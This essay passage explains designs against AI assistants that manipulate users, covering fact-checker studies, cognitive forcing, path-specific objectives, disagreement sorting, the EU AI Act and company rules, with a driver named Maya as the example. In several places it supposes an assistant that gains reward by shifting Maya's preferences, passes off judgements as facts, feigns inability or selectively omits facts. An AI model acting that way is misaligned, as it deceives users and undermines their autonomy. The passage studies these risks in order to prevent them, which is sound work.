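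*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI fact-checker that showed the evidence next to its verdict. The study asked 208 people to assess eight claims, and they could use the verdict or choose to do more research. 64% opened both documents provided for every claim, whereas only 10–28% of people in earlier studies had clicked on links to sources. Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

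Adding a written explanation did not significantly change how often people used the verdict, but it reduced checking. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. All the groups had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. The researchers also supplied the documents, whereas a system with its own objective could pick ones that favour it. Some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility even when they didn't know the source.

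Another approach is to withhold the AI's verdict until the user has made her own decision. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two related designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. Physicians in Xu and colleagues' study depended less on the AI when they made their own diagnosis first, but asking for an estimate beforehand did not protect the investors in Barron and Fries's study.

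When the question is about values, deciding first also leaves a record of what Maya wanted before the assistant said anything.

### Removing the reward for changing the user

Even if an assistant lets Maya argue or decide first, it may still earn more reward by changing her. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove that incentive. They call a part of the world, such as a user's preferences, "delicate" if designers would struggle to specify what it should be like and a system could easily do harm by manipulating it.

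In calculating the reward, Farquhar and colleagues cut the causal path that leads from the system's action to its reward through these preferences. Let Z(a) be the user's preferences after action a, and Z(0) her preferences after some default action, such as saying nothing. Ordinary training maximises the expected value of

U(a, Z(a))

whereas a path-specific objective maximises the expected value of

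U(a, Z(0))

The system still gets credit for the action's other effects, but the calculation uses the preferences the user would have had if the system had taken the default action.

Over ten of Maya's weekly trips, ordinary training would give the assistant 9 points for the remark about serious people and 8.1 for always recommending the coast road. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if Maya had never heard the remark. She would then reject the motorway all ten times, so the assistant would get nothing for the remark but still get 8.1 points for always recommending the coast road.

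The method doesn't require preferences to stay fixed. In an example from the paper, a robot earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short riverside path and 1 point for going the long way, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. A path-specific robot goes the long way, but takes the short path if the person happens to have fallen in already. Similarly, the assistant could follow Maya's tastes if they changed for some other reason.

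Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommendation service whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted because accurate recommendations kept showing people the same topics, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change preferences makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless.

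Developers also need a causal model of how users change and a way to observe preferences, and they must decide what counts as delicate. If only the weight Maya gives to scenery is delicate, the assistant can still increase its reward by exaggerating the landslip risk. If her estimate of the risk is delicate too, the assistant gets no reward for persuading her with a true warning. One solution would be to reward the assistant only when Maya accepts its advice and would also have accepted it if she had kept her original weight on scenery and believed the risk that the evidence supports.

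### Sorting the differences

Maya's assistant could combine several of these designs if it first sorted each disagreement by type.

| Type of difference | Example | Who may change | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The risk of a landslip | Whoever has the weaker evidence | Show the source and check it |
| Ability | Maya thinks the assistant can see live road closures | Whoever is wrong about the ability | Test it |
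| Goal | The weight on scenery | The assistant, or Maya if she asks for help in changing | Ask her and keep a dated record |

An assistant that follows the one-way rule would ask Maya how much a scenery point is worth to her before recommending a road, and store her answer where it can't edit it. It would then share the relevant facts, with their sources, and rank the roads using the value she gave. At first it would recommend the coast road. When the engineer's report arrived, it would show her the report and recommend the motorway instead.

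A system can mislead people by presenting one type of difference as another. If the assistant calls the coast road "wasteful", it presents a judgement about scenery as a fact. If it tells Maya that it can't plan a route along the coast today, it may be presenting its own objective as a lack of ability. Some claims belong to two types, such as that sea views leave drivers less tired. The assistant should have to support such claims with sources, and someone who doesn't profit from the result should check how it classifies them.

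An assistant can also use uncertainty about the user's weight. Suppose Maya's answers range from 0.9 to 1.1 depending on how the assistant phrases the question. If it stores 0.95, it will recommend the motorway every time the risk of a landslip is 10%. It should show her both roads and let her choose whenever the range includes the tipping point, which here is 0.96.

Sorting doesn't prevent selective honesty either, such as mentioning the roadworks on the coast road but not the new viewpoint. To detect this, an auditor could give two copies of the assistant the same data but opposite objectives. If the copies told Maya different facts, their objectives would be influencing what she hears.

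### Legal and company rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits only the more harmful kinds of manipulation. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. For the ban to apply, the techniques must also lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

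The ban took effect in February 2025. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission recognised that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to. The Commission also distinguished manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

The remark about serious people sets Maya back one minute by her original reckoning, so the ban would almost certainly not cover it. A similar loss for millions of drivers would be a harder case, because the Act also covers significant harm to groups.

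Some companies' own rules go further. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users to pursue their own agenda. Under the Spec, steering can include selective emphasis and omission, which would cover an assistant that mentioned only the roadworks. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It treats any influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

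These rules against steering and manipulation apply even when the harm is small. But they describe how the companies want their models to behave, and training on users' approval can still reward a model for breaking them.
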